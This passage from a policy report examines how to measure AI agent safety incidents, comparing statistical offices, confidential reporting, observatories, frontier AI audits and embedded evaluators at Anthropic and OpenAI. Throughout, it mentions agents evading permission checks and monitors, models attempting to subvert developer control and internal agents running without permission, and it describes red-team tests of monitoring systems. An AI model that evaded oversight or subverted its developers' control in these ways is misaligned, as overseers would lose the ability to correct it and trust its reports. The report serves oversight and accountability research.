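The differences are clearer with a single indicator, serious incidents per million agent sessions. Suppose everyone had agreed on what a serious incident is, and the three companies from the earlier example had these results in one quarter.

| Company | Agent sessions | Serious incidents | Incidents per million sessions |
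|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 million | 5,000 | 10 |
| B | 300 million | 3,600 | 12 |
| C | 50 million | 1,500 | 30 |
| All three | 850 million | 10,100 | 11.9 |

A statistical office could require all three companies to supply the figures they hold and publish the combined rate of 11.9, but it could not reveal that C's agents cause incidents three times as often as A's. If a regulator had to investigate any company with a rate above 20, the published figure would give it no reason to do so. The office would be useful for showing whether the industry was improving, which Parliament might need to know before changing the law.

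In a programme like ASIAS, C would learn that its rate was two and a half times the average and could ask the others what they did differently. The public might learn nothing unless the board agreed. C, the worst performer, could also decline to join. The average would fall to 10.75 incidents per million sessions (8,600 in 800 million), making the industry look about 10% safer.

NASA's system could publish a detailed account of how one of company C's agents evaded a permission check, but not the rate at which this happens. A system like Sentinel could produce a rate for each company if its partners were customers of all three companies. The contracts would determine whether it could publish those rates. Customers might also see different rates from the general public because they give agents different work.

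An observatory would have to estimate both the number of incidents and the number of sessions. Suppose it searched news reports and social media posts, much as the Loss of Control Observatory does, and found 900 incidents. If it estimated that there had been between 400 million and 1.6 billion sessions, it would put the rate between 0.6 and 2.3 incidents per million sessions, when the true rate was 11.9. If it had checked the incidents, it could still report that there had been at least 900. It could also name the companies involved, which none of the confidential systems would normally do.

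No single design gives the public a reliable rate for each company. The best combination would probably be a statistical office to collect session totals, a confidential channel for individual reports and an observatory free to publish its findings. The observatory could divide its count of public cases by the official session total, so it would have to guess one figure instead of two. A regulator would still need its own power to demand a single company's figures.

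### Whom confidentiality protects

Several of these systems promise companies secrecy, which could easily protect the companies at the public's expense. Stein and colleagues warn that when governments have offered full confidentiality for monitoring products after their release, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. In 2021, even the FAA's own safety inspectors still had no access to ASIAS's national trends, which could have helped them decide what to inspect. If AI data were kept secret in the same way, customers choosing between A and C would have no way to learn that one was three times as risky.

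The usual defence of confidentiality is that there would be much less to publish without it. NASA argues that people keep sending reports because they can go directly to NASA instead of to an employer or regulator. ASIAS's history also supports this defence, since its members shared sensitive data only after agreeing on protections.

The reply is strong for information that people must choose to share. An engineer who describes her own mistake tells investigators something they could not have demanded, because they did not know it existed. The reply is much weaker for session totals and other counts that software can produce automatically, since a legal notice can obtain these even if the company may dislike disclosing them. The NTSB's recommendations after the Washington collision fit this distinction, because the public database would contain measured distances between aircraft, not pilots'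 confidential accounts.

Aviation also limits confidentiality in a way that a reporting system for AI would need to copy. Confidentiality covers mainly near misses and everyday errors that might lead to a crash. A pilot can't avoid punishment for an accident by reporting it to NASA, and after a serious crash the NTSB investigates and publicly names the companies involved. AI has no established equivalent of the NTSB. If governments gave AI companies a confidential channel before creating a public investigator, a company could report a disaster there and then argue that it had done its duty.

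## Auditors and evaluators working inside companies

A statistical office can demand a company's count of incidents, but it can't easily tell from outside whether the company's monitors missed half of them. Someone working inside the company could examine the monitors. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small groups of outsiders do this, on quite different terms. A proposal from earlier that year would turn such work into a profession like financial auditing.

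### What auditors would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Because a model can do harm before its release, auditors would examine the whole company, not just its products. They might need training records, figures on how the company divides its computing power, records of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

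The paper describes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and consider risks across the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

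The levels would be useful labels for an indicator. Suppose a company reports that its agents tried to evade oversight five times in a quarter. At level 1, an auditor might test the company's monitor on examples the company supplied. At level 2, the auditor might also ask how staff decide which alerts to record. Readers could be sure that nobody had hidden other attempts only if the audit reached level 4.

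The paper recommends private auditors over self-assessment because self-assessment has a poor record in other industries. Publishing more information wouldn't be enough, since many details are confidential for good reasons and take expertise to interpret. Leaving everything to government would mean relying on officials to have the necessary skill, capacity and speed. The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, while governments would have final approval of the standards.

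Private auditors have a mixed record too. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. To prevent similar conflicts, the paper proposes requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. Several of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal. This is a reason to take the accreditation body seriously, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

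An audit also goes out of date when the company changes its product. The paper therefore proposes that each finding lapse when its assumptions stop being true, and that automated checks monitor fast-changing systems between the deeper assessments. These checks are the part of the proposal closest to indicators, because software can repeat the same measurement every day.

### METR at Anthropic

Outside testers have long had some access to models before release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version is too late, because a misaligned model could cause trouble inside the company months earlier. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures. Apollo cites the Hugging Face attack as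 an incident that final tests could not have caught.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic announced its main arrangement with such evaluators on 15 October. Reuters reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

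Embedded evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Anthropic may share architectural details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

The ban on customer data matters most for deployment indicators. METR is well placed to count what agents do inside Anthropic, which outsiders can otherwise hardly observe. But it can't read users' conversations to check figures about the public's use of Claude, so Anthropic would still need something like Clio for that.

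METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but have similar publication rights, while those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

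Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

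Some arithmetic supports him. Six people who each read 50 agent transcripts a day for 80 working days would read 24,000 transcripts. If one in 10,000 showed an agent evading oversight, they would expect to find about 2.4 cases, with a 9% chance of finding none. At one in 100,000, the chance of finding none would be 79%. Six people could still settle other important questions, such as whether the company's monitors cover every internal agent.

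Evaluators can use AI to search more transcripts, as METR and a researcher from another non-profit did after the Hugging Face attack. They had only six days on site, over three visits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the evaluators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missed key details. If an indicator relied on AI searches, the software would need to be tested on known cases before anyone trusted its count.

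### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei in September by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists them alongside METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Subject | Scale | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
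| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site | With redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
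| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Embedded researchers | Mainly for OpenAI's staff, with some public findings |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Apollo Research will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the records OpenAI will open, including relevant code, datasets, training results with the model's reasoning, and versions of the model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold records for technical or security reasons or to protect trade secrets, but has agreed not to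 withhold them just because they look bad.

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right will matter because, according to a passage quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or the evaluators establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

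METR's task at OpenAI is much narrower than its task at Anthropic. METR can choose its own priorities within one training run and will see saved versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and the alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors themselves, but they have not agreed on its scope.

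Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms an evaluator works under. From early December, Transluce staff can question a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their raw reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

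Goodfire studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. This work may be valuable, but it is closer to consulting than to independent observation.

### Whether this is what Altman promised

Transluce describes its own pilot as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

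OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply defends running pilots well, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept the promise. Altman set the standard himself, and Anthropic had come much closer to it a month earlier. Also, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and more time on site would not change that.

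Counting incidents wouldn't necessarily require access to Slack, since the main sources are transcripts and monitoring records. But an evaluator who sees only official records may not know what is missing from them. If an engineer mentioned on Slack that a new research agent wasn't connected to the monitors, that message would show that the official count was too low.

Employees could also tell an evaluator, but recent dismissals at OpenAI may discourage them. The company fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated grounds concerned improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and whether they justified dismissal is disputed. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. He calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon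 quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, says auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats OpenAI's dismissals as evidence against self-policing. Outsiders can't judge the individual cases without the evidence. But even if OpenAI had good reasons, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow now has more reason to stay silent. Written protection for conversations with evaluators would therefore help both sides.

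### Who pays, chooses evaluators and approves reports

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some respects but not others, and money is the least worrying part of several of these arrangements. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and this policy presumably covers the Hugging Face investigation. However, AI companies give METR access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to refuse fees.

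Goodfire's position is less clear. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining suggests independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a possible buyer.

An evaluator funded by donations still faces some financial pressure, because it might find it harder to raise money if it lost access to the leading companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges people to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay. In one such scheme, developers would pay into a common fund and a separate board would hire the evaluators. New York already plans to share the cost of its new AI office among large developers.

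Suppose a yearly programme cost $30 million and three developers paid in proportion to their agent sessions. With 500 million, 300 million and 50 million sessions, they would pay about $17.6 million, $10.6 million and $1.8 million. None could punish a critical evaluator by withholding payment. A company could pay less by underreporting its sessions, but that would make its incident rate look worse, which would partly offset the incentive to underreport.

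Companies currently choose who evaluates them. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce employees, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Thezvi considers all four of OpenAI's choices credible. The greater danger may come later, if a company invites back the evaluators whose reports it liked. A board that assigned evaluators to companies would prevent this.

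The power to end access gets less attention than payment. A company can end a six-week pilot without expelling anyone, by letting the agreement lapse. During the pilot, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of management but belongs to the organisation under assessment. The NRC's resident inspectors, by contrast, do not need a utility's invitation to return.

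Evaluators' rights to publish vary most. METR has the strongest rights, under its arrangement with Anthropic, but Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' reports. Transluce must give OpenAI its report in advance and accept redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information. The OpenAI board committee receives the unredacted report, so people with authority over the company will see unfavourable results even if the public does not.

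Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. As with incident reports to the authorities, this is a reason to delay publishing the details of the problems, but not the number found.

### Laws and promises that create demand

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several ways to create demand for audits. Governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health or defence. They could also settle which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies, because an insurer that has to cover a risk will want to know how large it is.

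Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, provides for outside audits. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A legal defence gives developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and a register could help expose such certifiers.

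The main instrument at national level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

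OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The difference between the accord and the promise matters because a narrow review of a few controls could satisfy the accord without giving anyone employee-like access.

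These measures would not necessarily produce comparable figures, because a law can require every developer to hire an auditor and still let each auditor ask different questions. A law that required a few common measurements in every audit and let the auditor choose the rest would be more useful for monitoring.

### From single studies to a regular series

In March 2026, METR described how one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. In October it reported a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Both tests found new weaknesses. Despite their similarities, they don't show which company has better monitoring, because the teams differed in size and the Anthropic test covered only some of the company's systems.

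The test environment also has to stay the same. OpenAI points out that an agent's performance depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of information and helps it recover from mistakes. If one company's agents had more time and better tools, they might evade a monitor more often even if the monitor were just as good.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a series. It assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically instead of being tied to product releases. The report examines whether internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without their developers' knowledge or permission. Its conclusion is a judgement based partly on what the companies chose to share, so a change between editions could reflect different evidence as well as a different level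 of risk.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, could also provide a starting point. This approach works well for a single report, but a yes-or-no claim soon stops being informative. Once evaluators find one attempt at subversion during internal use, they have disproved the claim that there were none, and finding ten more would not change that result. A count of attempts per million internal agent hours would continue to show whether the problem was growing.

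To calculate that rate, evaluators would first need a common definition of an attempt. For example, they would have to decide whether it counts if an agent switches off a log by mistake. They would also have to test the definition on the same transcripts at every company.

Evaluators would also need equal access at each company. Suppose companies A and B each have ten million internal agent hours in a quarter. At A, evaluators search all of them and find 30 attempts, a rate of three per million. At B, they are allowed to search only half and find 20. Dividing by all of B's hours gives two per million, which makes B look safer, but the rate in the hours they searched is four per million. Evaluators should therefore publish how much they searched and choose the sample themselves.

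Fixed dates would stop a company from inviting evaluators only in quiet periods or limiting them to one convenient training run. They would also make delays easier to see. METR published its reviews of the automated research section of Anthropic's February and August risk reports on 8 May and 5 November. That delay may be acceptable for a detailed review, but a simple count should appear sooner.

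The right to publish would have to cover models that only staff can use. Under Transluce's current terms, its public report can't include results for those models, so a series on internal deployment would omit the systems it was meant to track. Evaluators and companies could avoid arguing about every result by agreeing in advance to always publish a small table of figures. If a company refused access one quarter, the evaluators would enter "access refused" in the table rather than skip the quarter.
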